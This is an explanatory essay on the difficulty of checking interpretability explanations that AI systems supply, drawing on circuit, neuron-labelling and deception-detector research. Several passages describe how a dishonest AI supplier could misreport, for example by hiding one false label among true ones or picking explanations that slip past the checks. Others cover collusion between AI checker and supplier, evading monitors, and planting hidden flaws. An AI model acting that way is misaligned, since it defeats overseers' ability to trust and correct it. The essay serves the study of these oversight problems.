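# Why interpretability explanations supplied by an AI are hard to verify independently

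## What an AI-supplied explanation is

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Anyone with access to a network can read the numbers it consists of, but no programmer chose them; a training process adjusted them until the outputs were good. Interpretability researchers try to turn these numbers into statements a person can understand, such as "this part detects names".

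At first people wrote all interpretability explanations themselves. Now they often ask an AI system to label the parts of a network, describe how the parts work together, report on its own reasoning, or translate a network's internal states into text. The system that produces the explanation, the supplier, may be the network under study, a copy of it, or a different model. Someone who does not already trust the supplier needs a way to check the explanation, and if checking takes as much work as finding the explanation unaided, they have gained little by asking.

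### The parts of a network

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At each of the model's layers, every token in the text has a list of numbers called an activation, and the layer adds to these numbers before the next layer uses them. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, and each of its activations has 768 numbers.

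Each of those layers contains 12 attention heads, 144 in all. A head puts weight on certain earlier word positions and copies information from them to the current one. The layers also contain neurons, each of which computes a single number from the activation at its own position.

Researchers try to describe what an activation represents in terms of features. A feature is either a single neuron or a direction in the space of possible activations that they treat as representing one property of the text or the computation. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer directions and find them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a set of many thousands. Any one direction is therefore inactive most of the time, and researchers hope it has a single meaning when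 it is active. A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier fitted to predict a property chosen in advance, such as whether a name occurs twice, from activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activation contains that information, but the network may not use it. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour.

### One sentence, four explanations

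GPT-2 small continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how the model does this. The task, which they call indirect object identification, has since become a standard test case. They tested the model on 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of them. The average gap was 3.56 logits (a logit is the raw score the model converts into a probability), and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

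*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model's sparse features on the same task, reports the model's accuracy as only about 80%. The difference probably comes from scoring. Wang and colleagues compared two names, and the right name had an average probability of 49% on their data, so a third word could still have ranked first. Even the behaviour to be explained therefore depends a little on how it is measured.

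A feature label for this sentence would be a short phrase attached to one direction or neuron. An invented but typical example is "second mention of a person's name", for a feature that becomes active at the second "John". The label describes one part of the computation but doesn't explain what the rest of the network does with that feature.

A circuit covers more. The one that Wang and colleagues describe has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and its main line runs in three steps:

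1. Duplicate-token heads, working at the second "John", put weight on the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject), working at the final "to", pick up that record and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also working at the final "to", put their weight on the name that is left and copy it to the output.

The procedure is to find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other. When the researchers switched off every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with an average value, the model kept 87% of its usual gap between the names.

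A self-report is a model's own statement of how or why it reached an answer. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 small to answer questions, so this example supposes that a modern chatbot completed the sentence instead. If asked why it chose "Mary", the chatbot might reply that John is giving the drink, people do not usually give drinks to themselves, and Mary is the only other person there.

The remaining kind of explanation is an activation translated into text. One model takes the list of numbers at the final "to" and writes a description of it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) adds a second model that turns the description back into numbers. An invented example of a description is "about to name the person who receives the drink; not John". It reads well, but it may have a detail wrong. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name's identity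 and one for the position where it first appeared, and that position has the larger effect. "Not the name in that place" would therefore be closer to the mechanism than "not John", but few readers would think to ask for it.

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They give the example of a component that learns to write explanations by imitating human-written ones. This training rewards text that sounds right to people, but doesn't guarantee that the text is faithful.

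The imagined self-report about John the giver is plausible in this way because it is how a person would justify the answer. But if GPT-2 small worked like that, inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John gives anything should not change the model's answer, since John is still the giver. When Wang and colleagues tried such insertions, the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. The share was 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead, so the added length did not cause the rise. The circuit explains the result, because repetition no longer singles out John once both names occur twice.

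The repetition explanation is more faithful than the one about giving, but it does not account for all of the model's behavior. The model still ranked "Mary" higher in more than three-quarters of the altered sentences, where a pure repetition rule would have no basis for choosing, and Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens in those sentences. Jacovi and Goldberg expect explanations to be incomplete in this way, because an explanation is shorter than the thing it explains and so loses information. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs.

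People who read and rate explanations are measuring plausibility, not faithfulness to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a rater who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testing whether people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be a false claim about what drove the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, counts this kind of helpfulness as a third quality, utility, alongside plausibility and faithfulness, and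 warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence in a model's outputs.

(Wang and colleagues also use the word "faithfulness", for something narrower: how closely the circuit, run alone, matches the full model's performance on the task. The 87% is a score of that kind.)

### Why ask an AI at all

The main reason for using an AI to explain a model is the amount of work involved. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, and a person labelling one a minute would need about fifteen working weeks to label them all. That model was small even by 2019 standards, and current models are orders of magnitude larger. The labels also wouldn't explain how the parts interact. It took a team of five to find the circuit for the Mary and John sentence, which covers one narrow kind of sentence and leaves out most of what the neurons contribute.

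In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) describe human expertise as the bottleneck and survey attempts to get around it. In one earlier attempt, a 2023 OpenAI project, one language model wrote explanations of another's neurons. Researchers now commonly use language models to label sparse-autoencoder features as well. In such work, people decide which experiments to run and the model interprets the output. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 that also designs the experiments. They gave it the components of a known circuit and asked what each one does. In each round, the agent studies its latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses new experiments. One option is activation patching, in which the agent replaces part of the network's activation on one sentence with the value from another and records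 how the output changes. The agent averaged about 14 tool calls per component. Across six published circuits, including the Mary and John circuit, its descriptions were fairly close to those of the human experts but didn't consistently match them. A simpler set-up, in which the same model saw a fixed batch of results and answered once, did about as well.

Another reason, older and more ambitious, is that an AI might help people keep that same AI safe. The hope that a very capable machine could tell its makers how to control it dates from the 1960s at the latest. Yudkowsky (2001) developed it in some detail in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design document for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He proposed that an AI should follow a transparency rule: "Never try to conceal your actions or cognitive state from your human programmers." The rule supports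 a cycle of correction in which the programmers observe data produced by events inside the AI, use the data to build a model of the AI, compare the model with what they want, and make changes.

Yudkowsky meant the rule to get the AI's help, while it was still cooperative, in building safeguards that a later and worse version of it could not defeat. He did not expect the rule to restrain an AI that had already gone wrong, because such an AI might well try to hide its condition to keep the programmers from correcting it. His example of such a safeguard is a "poor man's flight recorder", a human-readable version of the AI's stream of thought, written to storage that the AI cannot alter, so that an intention to conceal would be recorded before any concealment began.

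The phrase "human-readable" is the weak spot. Tamper-proof storage protects the text after the AI has written it but doesn't ensure that the text matches the computation. In Yudkowsky's list of the steps in the correction cycle, the programmers construct "a (correct) model of the AI". This takes for granted that the model is correct, which is what someone who doesn't trust the supplier would want to establish.

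### Two ways a supplier can mislead

A supplier can be wrong without intending to mislead. In the study by Haklay and colleagues, Claude, in a single attempt, described head 9.9, one of the name-movers, as attending to whichever person is not acting and copying "the non-acting entity as the recipient". The copying is right, but the rest repeats the giver story. According to Wang and colleagues, other heads upstream determine which name is copied, based on repetition rather than on who acts. People make similar errors. Human researchers had labelled a head in another small model, Pythia-160M, a "previous-token head". When Haklay and colleagues rechecked it on 150 samples of ordinary text, it gave the previous token its highest weight only 42% of the time.

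An explanation can also mislead readers about its source. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude directly about the Mary and John circuit, it listed the heads and their functions from memory, yet while analysing those heads it never mentioned that it recognised the task. Its descriptions read as experimental findings, and a reader could not have told how much came from memory. To find out, the researchers gradually scrambled the experimental results. Claude's accuracy held up under moderate noise but fell sharply once noise made up more than about 70% of the data, so it was using the evidence at least in part. Nothing in the study suggests that Claude intended to hide anything.

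In deliberate misreporting, by contrast, the supplier has information that contradicts its explanation but gives the explanation anyway, because the false belief it produces serves some purpose. Testing a single false label gives the same result whether the supplier invented the label or made a mistake. The two cases differ when there are many labels and the checker can test only a few.

Suppose a supplier labels 1,000 features and makes honest mistakes on 5% of them, at random. A checker who tests 60 randomly chosen labels has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and can estimate the error rate from the results. Now suppose the supplier labels 999 features correctly and misdescribes the one it has reason to hide. The same 60 tests have a 6% chance of including that feature. The checker will most likely find no errors, which makes the false label more credible.

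A checker might test the supplier for deceit, for instance with a probe fitted to activations from cases where a model knowingly stated something false. Even a perfect probe of this kind would miss errors the supplier made honestly by misreading the evidence.

A dishonest supplier that knows how the checking works can search for a false explanation that the check will never expose. For example, if the checker only uses sentences in which one person gives something to another and only the giver's name is repeated, then "finds the recipient" and "finds the name that is not repeated" always predict the same answer. An honest supplier may also settle on the wrong explanation by bad luck.

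## When an explanation is easier to check than to produce

Some claims can be checked without trusting whoever supplied them. Anyone who doubts that 8,051 is 83 times 97 can do the multiplication in under a minute, and the result doesn't depend on who made the claim or why. Finding the factors takes longer, because a person who tries each prime number in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83. The gap becomes enormous with bigger numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together. Finding the primes from their product is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difficulty. But a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second, and the check is just as reliable if the pair came from an unreliable or hostile AI.

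An explanation of a neural network has a verification advantage if a checker can treat it in the same way. That takes four conditions:

- True explanations pass. 83 times 97 comes to 8,051 every time.
- False explanations fail, whoever supplies them. This condition is called soundness. Someone who offers 81 and 99 gets 8,019, however clever or well regarded they are.
- The check costs less than finding the explanation unaided. The fair comparison is with the best way of finding it. Since 8,051 is 90² − 7², anyone who notices this can write down 90 − 7 and 90 + 7 at once, so the saving here is smaller than those 22 failures suggest.
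- Passing establishes the property one cares about. The multiplication shows that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051. It doesn't show that they are prime, and someone who needs prime factors has more checking to do.

A sound test can have some chance of passing a false explanation, but the limit on that chance must hold for the worst false explanation as well as the typical one. If every false claim has a 50% chance of passing a test, its chance of passing twenty runs with fresh random choices is less than one in a million. A test that catches 95% of the mistakes people usually make is much weaker than it sounds, because a supplier who wants to mislead will choose from the other 5%, and running the test again won't help.

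A sound check must also be independent, meaning that it relies on nothing the supplier controls. Checking an answer by multiplication is no use if the supplier programmed the calculator. When an AI explains a network, it might influence which inputs the checker tries or how a second AI scores the results. If the AI is explaining itself, it also produces the activations that the checker measures.

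### What would the multiplication be?

Suppose an AI reports that a certain feature in a language model tracks deception. A safety team could monitor that feature while the model runs, but they would need a way to check the report, as multiplying the factors checks a factorization.

To check whether a feature tracks deception by the model, a team could read the texts on which the feature is most active. Researchers often test feature labels in roughly this way, and it takes little effort. But a feature that responds to stories about liars, or to the vocabulary of secrecy, would be most active on many of the same texts. A better test would compare the feature's activity on transcripts in which the model was known to be deceiving someone with its activity on transcripts in which the model was known to be honest.

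Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has examples reliably labelled as deceptive or honest. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A false statement isn't enough to show this, because the model may be mistaken or may be producing a learned response. One of their examples is a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It misleads Alice, but it probably isn't trying to make her believe anything. They compare this behaviour to a dog whining at the door because whining gets it into the garden.

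A harder case is a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have been concealing the bias deliberately, or only have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. If the supposed deception feature is active on these summaries, that supports the label in the first case and counts against it in the second.

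Role play causes similar trouble. Researchers have found it hard to get ordinary chatbots to deceive, so they often put the chatbots in a fictional situation that encourages it. This makes it unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or is following an instruction to play a liar. Smith and colleagues also show that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes. A statement that looks like a lie because the model contradicts it elsewhere may then be honest.

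An experimenter can make progress on individual cases by altering the prompt and watching whether the model's behaviour changes with what its audience believes. Similarly, one could test the dog by seeing whether it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. But testing a model this way takes a small research project for each transcript, whereas checking the factoring claim took one multiplication.

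Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem. One is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of its intentions. Another is to take the labels from the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, which they consider sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones. They think such approaches are valuable but not enough on their own. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* also suggests testing detection methods in games such as Liar's Poker or Among Us, where it is clear who is deceiving whom. That would give clean labels, though a model that bluffs because the game requires it is again close to playing a part.

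*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises a more basic difficulty. Calling a system deceptive describes its intentions, whereas interpretability research describes its algorithms, and researchers don't yet know how the two descriptions relate. This difficulty doesn't arise for the claim about 8,051, because both the claim and its test are arithmetic.

Smith and colleagues point out that many of these problems also arise outside interpretability, when someone tries to catch a lying model by asking it follow-up questions, since that person must also find out whether the questions work.

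### Is checking usually easier?

If checking were easier than producing in nearly every field, deception might look like an exception. People in AI safety have argued for years about whether checking is generally easier, mostly because they want to know whether humans can hand over alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) to AIs and check the results, which is a larger question than whether humans can check feature labels.

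Everyday examples suggest that checking is often easier than producing. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, mentions sudoku and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but little time to try out. Leike (2022), explaining OpenAI's alignment strategy in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, adds sports, smartphones and employees. An audience can tell who is winning without being able to play, and a firm can judge a worker's performance in far less time than the work took. Leike also estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

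Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 63% of the time, so 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks. Committees may also agree because they like the same plausible mistake. Still, Leike's point is that reviewers agree well above chance after spending about a hundredth of the effort it takes to write a paper.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) writes that in practical research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was responding to Yudkowsky, who argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot inspect the output of a very capable AI and tell whether its consequences will be good. Yudkowsky holds that an AI whose plan people can fully follow before it acts must be much weaker than they are in that field. Christiano thinks this position is probably wrong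 and certainly overconfident.

Sceptics reply that the optimists' examples are preselected. The class of problems that computer scientists call NP is defined, roughly, as those whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are very hard to solve, so checking is easier than solving for those problems, but the definition had already selected them for easy checking. For other tasks, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that halts (finishes running rather than looping forever), but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

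A customer who can't tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for one that obviously does. Someone checking an explanation of a network can likewise ask the supplier for a clearer one, but this helps only in part. The network stays as complicated as it was, and the new explanation may be clearer because it leaves more out.

Wentworth (2024) objects from experience in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He writes that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and that would have been worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have no reason to fix such flaws because buyers don't know what to look for. He expects alignment research done by AIs to go wrong in the same way, and he considers Christiano "completely out to lunch" on the matter. One commenter adds that they have no idea how to write down a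 test that would identify the best fridge by their own long-term values. Another is unpersuaded, because a buyer with limited time only wants a purchase that makes life better, and it's fine if a much longer search would have found something better still.

Much of this disagreement is about which condition matters. Leike and Christiano mainly compare the effort of checking work with the effort of producing it, and on that point they have the stronger case, because people constantly rely on work that they checked in less time than it took to produce. Wentworth and Yudkowsky ask whether the check finds the problems that matter, and an easy check can miss them. Leike himself mentions nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or ingredients that their makers claim because ordinary buyers have no laboratory to test them.

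### The argument against AI-supplied explanations

The sceptical case about interpretability doesn't need the claim that checking is hard in general. It can run as follows:

1. Claims about what a network computes have no equivalent of the multiplication. Researchers test them by proxies, such as how well a label predicts when a feature will be active.
2. Some false explanations pass these proxies, and a capable supplier can find them.
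3. The supplier influences part of the test.
4. The conclusion that people most want is that a network contains nothing harmful, and testing can't establish that.
5. Making up for these weaknesses takes as much work as explaining the network unaided.

If all of this is right, AI-supplied explanations lack a verification advantage where it would be most useful. Each step is open to challenge.

Narrow claims about what a network will do on particular inputs often have a quick test that plays the part of the multiplication. In the Mary and John sentence, for example, researchers cast doubt on the story that GPT-2 small picks "Mary" because John is the giver by inserting a sentence about Mary, which took very little work. The difficulty is knowing which test to run. The researchers thought of that experiment because they had already worked out the circuit, and a checker who had only the story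 about giving might not have thought of it. The claim that no such test exists is much more plausible for explanations that use words like "deception", which describe intentions.

Leike largely grants that a supplier may be able to find a false explanation that passes. He writes that inputs built to fool an evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones, and that even Go programs that beat every human have simple exploits. He also describes how a malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of that trick would pass the code. Yudkowsky adds that malice isn't needed, because training a model until a detector of bad thoughts stops going off produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

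Optimists reply that the checker can use an AI too. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a large codebase written by a language model. People are poor at finding subtle bugs, but if a second model points to one, they can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it. As some evidence for this, Leike reports an experiment at OpenAI in which people found 50% more flaws with a model's help than without it. The experiment shows that help works on flaws people can recognise, but not how many flaws both the people and the model missed. Researchers can estimate that number by planting flaws and counting how many the reviewers find, though only for the kinds of flaw they think to plant.

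Leike's stricter fallback is to discard whatever nobody can rigorously evaluate. He imagines a model that writes code relying on its "intuition" that some number is prime, with no evidence to offer. The reviewers should reject the code, even though the intuition may be correct. This protects soundness but gives up the condition that true explanations pass, and it could discard many true explanations if much of what a supplier knows about a network can't be rigorously evaluated.

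A second AI may also not be independent of the first. If two reviewers each miss one false explanation in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, one in a hundred gets past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, the figure may still be one in ten. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent systems could also agree that the checker will let the supplier's work through in return for a share of what they gain. This is speculation about systems far more capable than any in 2022. Shared errors can occur without such capable systems, but using a model from a different developer, or running the experiments without any AI, can reduce that risk.

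The sceptics' best example of a case where checking may take more work than producing comes from Leike's own essay. He asks whether reviewing code is still easier than writing it when the reviewer can't run it for fear of what it might do, and he allows that rewriting it from scratch could be less work than searching for a hidden flaw. However, a check can be quick to use even if it took a long time to develop. A team that spends a year establishing that a test is sound can then apply it to a million labels. But the test has to stay sound on cases unlike those the team studied, and Leike warns that anyone who relies on this without continuing to evaluate is "flying blind".

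### Showing that nothing is there

The remaining premise, about harmful mechanisms a network might contain, is the hardest to answer. "This circuit makes the model write insecure code whenever the prompt mentions a certain company" is a claim that something exists. A checker can give the model such a prompt, read the code, then switch the circuit off and repeat the test. A few runs can provide much of the evidence needed to check the claim, even if the supplier has lied about everything else.

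A claim that a model has no harmful mechanism covers every input the model could receive. Suppose one input in a million would set off such a mechanism. A checker who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about three million for a 95% chance. If the trigger is a particular phrase, random text may never contain it.

Checking the supplier's explanation claim by claim does no better. If one of 1,000 claims is false, a small random sample will probably miss it. Testing 50 claims finds it 5% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes 950 tests, so sampling saves little work. If the supplier left the harmful mechanism out of its explanation, all 1,000 claims may be true, and testing every one would not reveal the omission.

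Some claims that something is absent can be checked quickly. For example, 8,053 is prime, which means it has no divisors other than 1 and itself. Showing this by division means trying all 24 primes up to 89, and for large numbers this method takes far too long. The theory of prime numbers has let mathematicians find much faster tests. Nobody has a theory of neural networks that provides a similar way to check that a model contains no deceptive mechanism.

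Much of the hope for interpretability depends on being able to show that something is absent from a model. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, so that no trick would get a model to give out forbidden information. Nanda, who used to hold a similar view, wrote *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) partly in response. He now thinks that proving the absence of deception circuits is extremely hard, because a researcher who finds none may have missed one. He asks whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model, and has no answer. Interpretability tools leave part of every activation unexplained, and he suspects that models contain a long tail of odd special-purpose rules alongside their cleaner mechanisms.

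A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they can run only that part and leave out the rest, so they don't need to prove that the rest is harmless. One reply was that, as far as its writer knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had studied. Another was that the "understood" part might still hide something. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation could carry unwanted information in its exact values, and many pieces that make sense individually could combine into something that doesn't. The proposal is sound in principle, but researchers are far from being able to carry it out.

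Yudkowsky made Nanda's point more bluntly three years earlier, when he said that pictures of where a model directs its attention don't help us tell whether it was planning to kill us. He is much more confident than Nanda that the problem will stay unsolved. Christiano calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and largely ignorant of the field, though he agrees that the problem is hard and that many people are too optimistic about it. Nanda hedges his own forecast, saying that he can't predict what a large number of AIs doing interpretability research might discover.

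### Leads and certificates

An explanation can be useful even if it can't settle whether a model is safe. A certificate is an explanation that lets the checker stop looking, so it must be sound. A lead points the checker to where to look next, and it can help even if it is often wrong.

Suppose that one of a model's 1,000 features matters to an investigation, and that a careful test of a single feature takes an hour and gives the right answer. Finding the feature by testing in random order takes about 500 hours on average. If an AI offers a shortlist of ten that includes the right feature, the search takes five or six hours on average. If the AI is lying and has left it out, the checker spends ten hours on the shortlist and then searches the rest, for an average total of about 505 hours. A dishonest shortlist therefore adds about 1% to the work, provided the checker continues past it. A checker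 who trusted the shortlist and stopped after ten negative results would miss the feature. These figures assume that the test is reliable, which it may not be for a label like "deception".

Nanda holds a similar view. He sees interpretability as one of several imperfect layers of defence. He thinks it is especially useful for suggesting what might explain a model's strange behaviour, because researchers can test the suggestion by other means even if they don't fully trust the method that produced it. He is more hopeful about using it to show that a model is misaligned than to rule this out, and thinks that finding nothing is weak evidence that a model is aligned. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda recorded in July 2025, Wiblin writes that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", provided that other techniques fill the gaps.

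Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since changed its work to match. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he describes giving up the goal of understanding models completely in favour of methods the team can test on objective tasks linked to a safety goal. An Anthropic study of whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested partly encouraged the change, because simply pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction had worked better there than more complex methods.

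## Feature labels and the scores they are given

A label such as "second mention of a person's name" implies predictions about when a feature will be active, and anyone who can run the network can find out whether those predictions come true. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a score in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. In that project GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. Other researchers widely adopted the method, simulation scoring, which has three steps:

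1. GPT-4 reads excerpts of text together with the neuron's activity on each token, and writes a label.
2. GPT-4 receives the label without the activity and predicts, token by token, how active the neuron will be.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. A label scores 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

More than 1,000 neurons got a label that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took a score that high to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of what the neuron did when it was most active. But the vast majority of labels scored poorly, and most of the neurons with good labels were not very interesting. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

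### An overbroad label with a perfect score

The score depends heavily on which text the scorer sees. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that the score was based on ten excerpts, the five in which the neuron was most active and five picked at random.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a supplier labels it "the word 'stop'". Suppose also that the five top excerpts each contain one "don't stop" or "won't stop", and that the feature has a value of 10 on "stop" and 0 on every other word. The five random excerpts probably don't contain "stop". If they don't, a scorer who follows the label predicts every value correctly, and the label scores 1.0. The accurate label, which mentions "don't" and "won't", gets the same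 score.

Replacing the random excerpts with five that contain "stop" in some other phrase, such as "bus stop", leaves the accurate label's score at 1.0. The overbroad label predicts activity at ten words when the feature is active at only five, and its score falls to 0.70. That score is still fairly high for a label that is wrong at half the words where it predicts activity, because the correlation also counts the 190 words where it correctly predicts no activity.

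A label can also be too narrow. If three of the five top excerpts use "don't" and the supplier writes "'stop' after 'don't'", the label scores 0.77 even on the original ten excerpts. Simulation scoring is therefore better at catching labels that miss some of a feature's activity (low recall) than labels that cover too much (low precision). Bills and colleagues at OpenAI credit their teammate Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that their labels were too broad.

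Random excerpts rarely expose an overbroad label because most words are rare. If one excerpt in 200 contains "stop" in some other phrase, five random excerpts have about a 2.5% chance of including one. Huang and colleagues make the same calculation for a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". A supplier could choose such a label knowing that it would almost certainly pass the test, so the score is not sound.

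Simulation scoring also covers only what makes a neuron active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make later layers start the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would get the same score in both cases, though the neuron's function would differ.

### The same neuron on different text

A label can be accurate on one collection of text and wrong on another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes this happening in BERT, an early language model from Google. Researchers usually interpreted a neuron by collecting the sentences on which it was most active and looking for what they had in common, which was often obvious. But when Bolukbasi and colleagues took sentences from a different dataset, the same neuron could seem to stand for something else, and one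 neuron appeared to have three different meanings.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" describes an illusion in which a neuron appears to encode one simple concept but actually encodes something far more complex. Directions that combine several neurons produced the same effect. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. If a neuron responds to a complicated mixture of sentences, and all the sentences about music in a dataset happen to fall in one part of that mixture, the neuron will look like a music neuron on that dataset.

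Simulation scoring doesn't help here if the excerpts used for the score come from the same collection as those used for the label. A checker can easily use a different collection, but then has to decide how many collections are enough. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) responds to the same worry with guidelines for writing labels that remain valid in a broader range of the contexts where a feature is active.

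### Testing the best labels again

Huang and colleagues tested high-scoring labels by looking for mistakes in them. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, another language model, GPT-3.5, listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put each one in a sentence. If the neuron was inactive on one of them, the label was too broad. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid.

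The neurons were active on 64% of the words that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the words on which the neurons were active. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence. Another, supposedly for four-digit years, was active on 1959 but not on 2003. The labels do contain information. They scored 0.56 on F1, a measure that combines the two percentages, while labels paired with random neurons scored 0. But the labels with the highest simulation scores did no better than the others (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a strong correlation is hard to find in such a narrow range. Still, a checker could not have used the simulation score to pick out the most reliable of these high-scoring labels.

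These tests show whether a neuron's activity matches its label, but the network may not use that activity. Huang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether it does. For example, a model completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". If the model still answers "2024", the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

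The researchers ran such tests on tasks such as converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They patched increasing shares of the neurons and compared three ways of choosing them: at random, by how well a relevant label had scored, or by how closely a neuron's activity followed the relevant words. On most tasks, choosing by label score did about as well as choosing at random. It did better for numbers, but in every case it did far worse than choosing by activity.

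Huang and colleagues suspect that neurons are the wrong thing to label, because they never found a task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer. But that can't be the whole explanation for the poor results, since the same network contained relevant neurons that the researchers didn't find using the labels. When neurons were chosen by activity instead, the best 20% in the first layer accounted for 80% of the effect.

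The patching test is a better check than simulation scoring, but it takes more work. The checker has to think of a task that depends on the labelled concept and that the model always gets right. Huang and colleagues tested concepts that covered 27% of the labels. A failed test is also hard to interpret, because the neuron might matter in some other task.

The wording of the labels made them harder to check. One label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it isn't clear whether this covers question marks. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". If the neuron is inactive on "mozzarella", someone defending the label can say it was never meant to cover individual ingredients. Huang and colleagues conclude that a programming language might be better than English for writing explanations.

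### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried labelling sparse-autoencoder features in networks that could not have learned anything. They trained autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts):

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
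- a copy in which random numbers replaced every parameter
- a copy in which random numbers replaced everything except the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the input and output
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so that no word looked the same twice.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. The same model scored the labels by a newer method called fuzzing, in which the model gets a label and some text with certain words marked, and judges whether the feature is active on the marked words. This takes less compute than predicting the feature's activation on every token.

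The labels for the random networks scored about as well as the labels for the trained ones, and only the control was clearly different. Other standard measures of autoencoder quality gave broadly similar results at every model size the researchers tried.

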